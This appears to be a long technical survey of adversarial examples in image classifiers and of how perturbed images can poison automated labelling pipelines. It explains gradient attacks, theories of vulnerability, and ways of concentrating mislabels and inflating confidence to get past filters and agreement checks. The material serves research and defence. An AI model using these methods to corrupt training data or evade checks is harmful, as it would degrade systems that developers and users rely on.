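Goodfellow and colleagues argued, partly from how researchers design networks, that the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Both functions consist of straight pieces, and researchers favour them because they make training easier. The older sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response with flat ends, where the gradient almost disappears, so developers tune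 sigmoid networks to work mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle. Goodfellow's group also said that LSTMs, which process sequences, are designed to behave very linearly.

FGSM needs a network's linear pieces to be long, because the gradient at the original picture has to remain reasonably accurate all the way to epsilon. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the same units remain active, but a different set of weights applies once a change to the picture switches some of them on or off. *Semantic Router* (2025) reports clear local linearity in current models that take both pictures and text, provided the step is small enough that few units switch. The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the step grows.

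Researchers can check how far the linear approximation holds. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) raised the FGSM step from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.001 and compared the actual fall in the score with a linear prediction. It called a network strongly linear if the two agreed up to twice the step that first caused a misclassification. *SORA* (2026) describes another measure, which Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a training penalty. This measure takes two random points near the picture and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with a linear interpolation of the losses at the other two.

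*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the fall in accuracy under FGSM as a proxy for how linear a network is. This is weaker evidence, because accuracy can also fall when images lie close to a decision boundary, however curved the loss is. Using this proxy also assumes the link between linearity and vulnerability that the linear explanation is meant to establish.

FGSM also needs a usable gradient at its starting point. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) notes that FGSM performs well on ReLU networks, but reports that it was much less effective at points not chosen to lie near the training data, where gradients were vanishingly small.

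### Transfer through shared weights

The linear explanation could also explain why one network misclassifies adversarial examples made for another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained with current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data because it has to learn patterns that also hold for new pictures. Networks that resemble it would therefore share its weight directions, even if they were trained on separate halves of the data.

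Suppose an attacker builds the perturbation $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ for one linear model and adds it to a picture that a second model, with weights $v$, will classify. The second model's score changes by

$$\epsilon \sum_i v_i\,\text{sign}(w_i)$$

Let all the weights of both models be 0.01 or −0.01, as in the invented example, and let $q$ be the share of inputs for which the two weights have the same sign. The shift is then about 10.5 × (2q − 1). If the signs match only by chance, $q$ is a half and the perturbation acts like noise. At 60% agreement the shift is 2.1, and at 70% it is 4.2, enough to overturn a score of 4. At 60% agreement, an attacker can get the same 4.2 by doubling epsilon. This would explain why transfer rose sharply when Szegedy's group enlarged its perturbations.

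A linear model's misclassified pictures form a broad region, so they can overlap with another model's errors even where the two decision boundaries differ. Small, isolated pockets of errors would overlap only by luck. A perturbation $r$ also shifts the linear model's score by $w \cdot r$ regardless of the picture, so a perturbation made for one panda picture should work on others.

### Many small steps

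An attacker who doubts that the gradient holds over the full distance can take smaller steps and compute it again after each one. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\Big\}$$

If a pixel has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, or beyond black or white, the clipping function sets it to the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 16 grey levels, this gives 20 steps, so a pixel can still reach its limit if one or two steps go in the opposite direction.

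On a linear two-class model, the signs of the gradient never change, so sixteen steps of one grey level produce the same image as one step of sixteen. If several small steps work better than one large step on a deep network, the network's loss must be curved over the distance the attack covers.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a Google classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. FGSM halved its accuracy at an epsilon of 2 grey levels, but accuracy then stayed roughly constant up to 32. Akhtar and Mian cite error rates of 63% to 69% over that range. In a strictly linear model, sixteen times the epsilon would move the scores sixteen times as far, so the plateau is hard to explain without curvature. Accuracy fell to almost zero by 128 grey levels, but by then people could not recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM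 at every epsilon below 48.

Both attacks are untargeted, so on ImageNet, which has many dog breeds, they often make the network mistake one sled dog for another. To cause more serious mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, Kurakin and colleagues also changed the image in small steps towards the class the network gave the lowest probability. This targeted version made Inception v3 misclassify most pictures even at fairly small values of epsilon.

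Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the same procedure from a random point within epsilon of the picture and call it projected gradient descent (PGD). They treat every attack of this kind as an attempt to solve one problem, finding the permitted perturbation with the highest loss:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x + r,\, y)$$

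FGSM tries to maximize the loss in one step. To see how well repeated steps do, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. They did not prove this, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss may exist.

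### Why resisting one step proves little

FGSM can reveal a weakness in a network but can't rule one out, because other pictures within epsilon of the original may still fool the network. Mądry and colleagues cite an extreme case from 2015, in which Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at an epsilon of 0.7. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which a classifier can only guess at. The network scored 70% only because FGSM missed the worst perturbations.

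A network can become resistant to FGSM without becoming much more robust. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 network already trained on one-step adversarial examples. Its loss curved sharply close to each picture, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards the misclassified pictures further out, an effect called gradient masking. A one-step attack aimed at the least likely class produced an error rate of 26.6%. The rate rose to 64.8% when the researchers first moved every pixel by half of epsilon in a random direction and then used the other half for a gradient step. Two gradient steps without the random start produced a rate of only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a first step along the gradient.

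One-step examples made for a different network, Inception v4, also exposed the problem, causing a 36.3% error rate on the same model. An attacker without the model's weights therefore did better than one who used them in a single-step attack, which is a reason to suspect gradient masking.

The gradient is only a rough guide to the best perturbation on ordinary networks too. Tramèr and colleagues compared one-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.13 on a standard Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. On a linear two-class model it would be 1. Two random sign patterns on an image of 150,528 values would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.003, so the first gradient does carry information about the better direction. But on the standard network, the one-step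 attack produced only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack did.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows gradient masking developing during training. Early on, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts, but by the end PGD raised it much more. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds that, after such a collapse, an attacker could do more damage by moving less than the full epsilon along the gradient's signs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes the error of the linear approximation as a warning sign, since a defence that increases this error may stop one-step attacks without making the network more robust.

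One-step tests also overstate the robustness of networks that resist stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Both attacks used an epsilon of 8 grey levels. Testing a labeller with FGSM alone therefore gives only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack. The true figure can be far lower. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on one-step examples with a random start, and it scored over 90% against that attack but 18% against 20 steps of PGD.

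## Tests of the linear explanation and its rivals

If deep networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, one large step along the signs of the gradient should mislead them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was therefore also a test of the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Model | Data | Epsilon | Error rate | Mean confidence in wrong labels |
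|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An epsilon of 0.25 is a visible change, about 64 of the 255 grey levels in every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel is nearly always either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The examples therefore meet the definition, but they are much less striking than the panda, which needed 0.007. The error rates in the table show that one gradient is a good enough guide for a step roughly four times the size of the smallest L-BFGS changes on MNIST, but they do not establish that the network is linear over the whole distance. The CIFAR-10 figure is on a different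 scale because preprocessing gave the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The RBF network is the exception. Its units respond only to inputs near a stored centre, so its confidence falls in every direction away from the training data. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but with almost no confidence, compared with 60.6% confidence on clean digits. This fits the linear explanation, since the least linear model was the least confident in its mistakes. But RBF networks weren't a practical solution, because they generalise poorly, and every deeper version the group tried that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

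### Broad regions of error

Goodfellow and colleagues looked for the pockets that Szegedy's group had proposed. They took a picture of a 4, varied epsilon forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction, and recorded the scores of all ten classes. Small pockets would have made the label flip to a wrong class and soon flip back. Instead, the wrong labels held over wide ranges of epsilon, and the scores followed long straight lines.

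The result is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets, at least along this line. It is weaker evidence for linearity, because a maxout network is built from linear pieces and the only open question was how long they are. The plot also covers just one image and one direction.

A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so the explanation also predicts that models will give confident answers to meaningless inputs. The group fed 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to its MNIST models and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network had an error rate of 98.35%, with a mean confidence of 92.8% on those errors. Softmax regression had an error rate of 59.8%, and the RBF network made no errors.

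### Do different models make the same mistake?

If adversarial examples transfer because deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, that classifier should assign those examples to the same wrong classes as the networks do. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network, kept those it misclassified, and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network.

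The softmax classifier assigned the maxout network's wrong class to 54.6% of these images, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network misclassified fewer of them. Among images that softmax and maxout both misclassified, they gave the same class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and maxout, the figure was 54.3%. Dividing the first pair of percentages by the second gives error rates of about 65% for softmax and 29% for the RBF network.

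Softmax and maxout agree strongly, but this doesn't show that linearity is the cause. Two models that had learned the same misleading patterns from the same digits would also agree, whether or not their responses were linear. The RBF network's 54.3% is also a problem for the linear explanation, since that model was meant to be the nonlinear contrast. The group answered that RBF networks also have a strong linear component. It conceded that its hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transfer.

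The group also tested whether adversarial examples depend on quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove. It trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged them. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those designed against one member. The twelve networks shared a design and a training set, so the test shows that averaging over random variation in training doesn't remove the weakness. It is weak evidence about ensembles of different designs trained on different data.

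Learning what digits look like, as well as how to label them, didn't help either. A generative model with 0.88% error on clean digits had 97.5% error under FGSM at an epsilon of 0.25.

### Linearity is not enough: boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the premise that many inputs and a linear response are enough to produce adversarial examples. The shift $\epsilon m n$ grows with the number of inputs $n$, but if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score $w \cdot x$ that the attacker has to overcome grows at the same rate, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

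They checked this by enlarging MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. A linear support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples, had 2.7% error at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.164 and 0.155 respectively, so the extra pixels hardly helped the attacker. However, most pixels in the enlarged images are copies of their neighbours, so the experiment tests only the effect of resolution and doesn't cover problems where additional inputs carry new information.

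Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In their 100 by 100 images, the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights every pixel on the right equally. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then also place the image between the two classes. The classifier is perfectly linear and has 5,000 active inputs, yet this change requires an epsilon of 0.5. The example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples, though not the weaker claim that a linear model can have them.

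Their own explanation starts from the observation that real images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images. Within that part, the boundary has to separate the classes. Outside it, the training data barely constrain the boundary, which may tilt until it runs close alongside the images. Let $D$ be the distance between the mean images of two classes, and $\delta$ the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining those means. If the boundary passes through the midpoint, its distance from each mean is

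$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\delta$$

The boundary is as far as possible from both means when the angle is zero, and it almost touches them when the angle is close to 90°.

Tilting costs little accuracy if the images hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data with variance $v_z$ in that direction and $v$ in the direction the boundary originally faced, tilting from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the label of a share

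$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

of the data. With $v = 1$ and $v_z = 0.000001$, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the tilt is directly away from the line between the means, it also brings the boundary more than six times closer to them. Ordinary test accuracy would reveal almost nothing.

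Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for the tilt. They replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably, and trained without regularisation. The classifier fitted every corrupted training image by tilting to 87°. Its adversarial perturbations became faint and looked like noise, much as those for GoogLeNet do. On real threes and sevens, the angle rose from about 4° to 83° as they weakened the regularisation, and test error was lowest at an angle in between.

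They suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem, but didn't test this on a deep network. Transfer is difficult to reconcile with this explanation. There is no obvious reason for networks that overfit different images to tilt the same way, yet Szegedy's group found some transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. FGSM is useful whether or not the boundary is tilted, because the gradient points towards it either way.

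### How many straight pieces does the attack cross?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, attacked a different premise, that a network is roughly linear between an image and its adversarial version. In a ReLU network, each linear piece ends where a unit switches on or off. If the input to a unit changes from $q$ to $r$ along a straight line, and the two have opposite signs, the unit switches at the fraction

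$$\frac{-q}{r-q}$$

of the way. A unit going from −1 to 3 switches after a quarter of the distance. The algorithm divides the line at every such point in the first layer, then repeats the procedure within each piece for the next layer. The result is an exact list of the linear pieces along the line.

The researchers drew lines between test images and FGSM examples that the network misclassified, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These lines crossed many pieces, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. For normally trained networks on one of the data sets, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the cases ran from 0.99 to 1.76. In about a quarter of the cases, the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one.

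Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that crossing many pieces doesn't matter if their slopes are nearly the same, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. They found an average error above 250%. This damages the linear explanation more than the number of pieces crossed, because it shows that the straight-line estimate of the network's output is poor over the distance of the attack.

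FGSM can work despite an error this large, because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components. If an error of 250% means that the gradient became three and a half times as long without turning, FGSM would still take the right step. The percentage doesn't separate changes in length from changes in direction. But on Inception v3, Tramèr's group found that one-step and multi-step perturbations pointed in quite different directions, so the gradient there probably changes in direction as well as length.

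The same paper reports that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the tested lines. This can fit the linear explanation, even though Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that more nonlinear models would be more robust. Small weights limit how much an attack can change a linear score, so a network with a straight but shallow response is both more linear and harder to fool.

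### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not see

All these explanations treat the sensitivity as a defect in how the network fits the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it comes from patterns that really do predict the correct label. For two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

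$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{r}\, y f(x+r)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

An invented problem with two independent measurements shows the effect. In one class, measurement A averages 1 and measurement B averages 0.1. In the other class the averages are −1 and −0.1. The standard deviation is 1 for A and 0.05 for B, so B varies little and separates the classes better. The most accurate linear classifier gives B forty times the weight of A. An attacker may change each measurement by 0.2:

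| Classifier uses | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 84% | 79% |
| B only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, with the most accurate weights | 98.7% | 7.6% |

The best classifier in this example also tilts its boundary along a direction of low variance, as in Tanay and Griffin's theory. Here, though, the tilt improves accuracy on new data, so removing it with stronger regularisation would reduce that accuracy. Their theory allows for useful tilts, but they expected overfitting to cause the tilt in deep networks.

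In an experiment that bears on this difference, Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary trained classifier and chose a target class $t$ for each training image. They altered the image slightly until the classifier labelled it $t$, and stored it with that label. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a clear photograph of a dog marked "cat". They then trained a new network on this set in the usual way and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

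In one version, they drew each target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible shapes in the second version would label clean images of dogs "cat" and get nearly everything wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
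| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs, and the new network learned them even when the visible content pointed to another class. If adversarial perturbations only exploited quirks in how one network fit its training data, the new network could not have learned anything useful from them.

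The altered sets also resemble what a labelling pipeline would produce if an attacker had changed every image, because each stored label is the one the fooled classifier gives. The network trained on those labels lost 9 to 52 percentage points of accuracy.

In a companion experiment, the group generated images containing mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack, although the images included no adversarial examples. When the group repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. The choice of training data can thus make a network more or less vulnerable even when the training method stays the same.

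### Replies to the relabelling experiment

Goh replied that some visible information might leak into the version with random labels. An alteration towards "cat" could make the picture look slightly more like a cat, even to a robust classifier. He measured this leakage and found it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. It can't explain the result of the fixed-rule version, where the visible content favours the wrong class, so that version's 43.7% accuracy is the safer figure.

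Nakkiran, in a reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks. A network trained on the perturbed images, with their apparently wrong labels, did not learn to classify clean images. Such examples can therefore fool one network without containing features that help classify images in general. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and that networks will remain vulnerable as long as nothing in training discourages the use of these features.

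They also take Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. If perturbations transfer because models learn similar brittle patterns, perturbations that teach nothing should not transfer. In their own test, they made fixed-rule examples with a ResNet-50 and trained five network designs on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that scored higher on clean images. The test covered only five designs, but it connects transfer to what a network learns from the data, which the agreement test on MNIST couldn't do.

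People may be able to see some of the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical commentary, describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give and did better than chance on most of the adversarial images. Guessing a machine's answer from a short list is much easier than noticing that an ordinary-looking picture has been altered, so the result is weak evidence of whether a reviewer would catch one.

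### Features that share directions

Recent work has looked inside networks for the cause. Researchers often assume that a network represents a property, such as "has fur", as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer outputs. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles. It can represent more properties than that if it lets their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If $a_i$ is the strength of property $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, of length one, the network's reading of property $j$ is

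$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other properties. It usually stays small because few properties are present in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. For example, if 200 properties each overlap with $v_j$ by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 1 to the reading. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied inside the network.

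Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When few inputs are active at a time, such a network stores more of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. They trained 30 networks with different levels of input activity and attacked each with a change of 10% of the average input length. More superposition generally meant a larger reconstruction error under attack, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

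Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction on a real classifier, ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate each layer output with a few active features, on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the network. The autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained versions better, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. The multi-step attack PGD increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but FGSM increased it only to 128. They compared the attacked images with clean ones, so the result doesn't show how many active features an equally large random change would add.

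The toy result is good evidence that superposition can make a network vulnerable. The non-robust features explanation would also predict the ResNet18 result, because a network that stops using brittle patterns has fewer features to store. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes in real models, since nobody has a way to change superposition directly in those models.

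Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two ideas in a similar toy network, where 30 inputs are strong and 70 are weak. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak inputs at all four activity levels tested. The design nearly guaranteed this result. At the lowest activity level, the attack was roughly five times as large as the full value of a weak input, so no network could have reconstructed those inputs under attack. Elimadi also chose the activity levels from the range where adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

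Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the label is the class with the largest total. The researchers could therefore verify that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the true one. The network squeezes the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W$ is the matrix that does this and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the correct and the wrong class, the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length is proportional to

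$$W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Because of the overlap, this changes the evidence for unrelated classes as well as for classes $j$ and $k$, which is why the perturbation looks arbitrary. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the network is linear and its gradient follows the formula with or without superposition. The transfer result is stronger evidence. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted structure in image classifiers with an added narrow layer, and conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

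### What each account explains

The accounts are partly compatible, because a network could learn brittle patterns from its data, store them in overlapping directions and respond to them almost linearly over short distances.

| Account | Facts it explains | Facts it leaves over |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linear response | Directed changes do far more than noise of the same size; one gradient step often works; models give confident answers to noise | Some linear problems have no adversarial examples; repeated steps work much better than one |
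| Boundary tilting through overfitting | Accurate classifiers can have boundaries close to their images; perturbations look like noise; vulnerability depends on regularisation | Examples transfer between networks trained on different images; relabelled adversarial images teach useful patterns |
| Non-robust features | Relabelled adversarial images teach useful patterns; examples transfer; the choice of training data affects robustness | Nakkiran's examples work without teaching anything useful; the account doesn't describe how a network stores or combines the patterns |
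| Superposition | Attacks change evidence for unrelated classes; transfer rises when networks arrange their features alike; adversarial training reduces overlap in toy networks | Linear classifiers with two classes have adversarial examples although they read only one direction; the contribution in real networks is unknown |

The relabelling experiment is the hardest result to explain by overfitting alone. It also suggests that a more accurate labeller isn't necessarily safer, since some of its accuracy can come from brittle patterns.

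## Why ordinary label checks miss deliberate errors

No labeller is perfect, so one ambulance labelled "minibus" does little harm. To corrupt a data set, an attacker has to cause the same mistake many times. The attacker alters photographs of ambulances until a model labels them "minibus", then posts them where a developer's crawler will find them. The labelling pipeline downloads the pictures, resizes and compresses them, and runs the labeller. The labeller still labels some of them "minibus", and those it labels with enough confidence to pass the filter enter the training set.

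A labeller's ordinary errors are usually spread over many classes, but an attacker chooses which pictures are mislabelled, which label they get and often how confident the labeller is.

Suppose a data set has a million images in 500 classes, and the labeller is 97% accurate. An attacker supplies 1,000 of the images, all altered ambulances, and the labeller marks 800 of them as "minibus". The data set also contains 2,000 correctly labelled minibuses.

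| | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 30,000 | about 30,770 |
| Overall accuracy of the labels | 97% | 96.92% |
| Planted ambulances among the "minibus" images | 0 | 800 of 2,800, or 29% |

The last row leaves out the labeller's ordinary errors in that class. Overall accuracy falls by only about 0.08 percentage points, but more than a quarter of the minibus class is now ambulances.

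### Scattered and concentrated errors

Neural networks can learn from mostly wrong labels if the errors are scattered. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled digits to MNIST for every correctly labelled one, and a convolutional network still scored over 90% on clean test digits. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so for images of any given digit, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong digits got about 10. Because the wrong labels were spread evenly, their effects on the network roughly cancelled out.

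To reach 90% accuracy, the network still needed about 2,000 correct labels when random labels outnumbered them ten to one, and 10,000 at fifty to one. Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular classes, and the network still performed well as long as the correct label stayed slightly more common than any other. But they assumed that errors come from a random process, not an adversary, and in their tests the wrong label never depended on the individual picture. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives a proof that supports the result for evenly scattered errors, and leaves other patterns to future work.

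Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, worked out how much the pattern matters. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the labels in each class is wrong (here epsilon is not the size of a perturbation), and the errors are spread evenly over $s$ other classes. The correct label stays the most common as long as

$$1 - \epsilon > \frac{\epsilon}{s}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \epsilon < \frac{s}{s+1}$$

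With ten classes and errors spread over all nine wrong ones, the limit is 90%. If every error in a class goes to the same wrong label, it is 50%. Tests on CIFAR-10 roughly follow this pattern. The table gives accuracy on clean images for networks trained with CleanLab, a method that removes images whose labels look wrong:

| Share of wrong labels | Errors go to one class | To two classes | To five classes |
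|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 50.7% |

By this reasoning, the attack in the invented example might well fail. If the data set has 2,000 correctly labelled ambulances, 29% of its ambulances are labelled "minibus", well below 50%. The attacker would do better to choose a narrower target. If all 800 planted pictures show yellow ambulances and the data set has only 300 others, 73% of its yellow ambulances have the wrong label.

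Oyen and colleagues found that errors that depend on the picture can do damage at much lower rates. In the worst-case pattern, the errors fall on images that clearly belong to their class. On artificial two-dimensional data, errors that depend on the picture reduced accuracy significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. The evidence from photographs was much weaker. With 20% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 88.2% when the errors depended on the picture and 88.5% when they depended only on the class. But the photograph tests did not use the worst-case pattern, and average accuracy can hide serious damage to a small group of images.

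These experiments put wrong labels on unaltered pictures, but a planted picture of an ambulance also contains a perturbation. In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, networks learned useful patterns from such perturbations. A downstream model might therefore associate the perturbation with minibuses and still recognise ordinary ambulances. Research on label noise explains why concentrated errors are more dangerous than scattered ones, but it doesn't provide a way to predict how much damage a given number of altered pictures would do.

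### Confidence cut-offs

A confidence cut-off helps when wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. It stops many minimal adversarial examples, but not an attacker who keeps altering the picture after the label has changed. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, even the one-step FGSM attack made a maxout network assign wrong labels with an average confidence of 97.6%.

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) did this in *Calibration Attacks* by searching for small perturbations that raise or lower confidence. They could skew it badly with few queries and no access to the weights. In a labelling pipeline, raising confidence is more useful to the attacker, because it could take the confidence on a picture that the labeller already gets wrong from 0.70 to above the cut-off. Lowering confidence would only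 make the filter discard the attacker's own pictures.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked the confidence scores of four models that answer questions about images. They changed each pixel by at most 8 grey levels and required the answer to stay exactly the same. Before the attack, they set a confidence filter to accept 10% of wrong answers. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and benchmark, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, on a test in which half of all answers were wrong.

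The strongest attacks in that study require the attacker to know which answers are wrong, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on the damage. Attackers can meet this requirement in adversarial mislabelling because they know what the photographs show. But the attacks also used the model's weights, and the perturbations transferred poorly to other models. A cut-off is therefore much more useful if the attacker has neither the labeller nor a close substitute.

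The developer could instead use a separate model to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how often such a checker scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The average was only 66% on clean images and 57% when the attacker had no access to the checker. It fell below the guessing rate, to 48%, when the attacker could query the checker's scores, and to 29% when the attacker had its weights.

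### Agreement among several models

A developer can have several models label each picture and discard any picture on which the models disagree. This catches errors that only one model makes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found widespread disagreement even among leading language models, which suggests that their errors differ enough for this check to be useful.

Models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority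 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined 1,503 wrong answers to questions about medical images. When a model answered each question again without seeing the first answer, it was right only 125 times, and about 76% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. *JABER* (2026) proposes a statistical method that estimates whether a label is correct and whether the models share a bias, so that agreement doesn't automatically count as confirmation.

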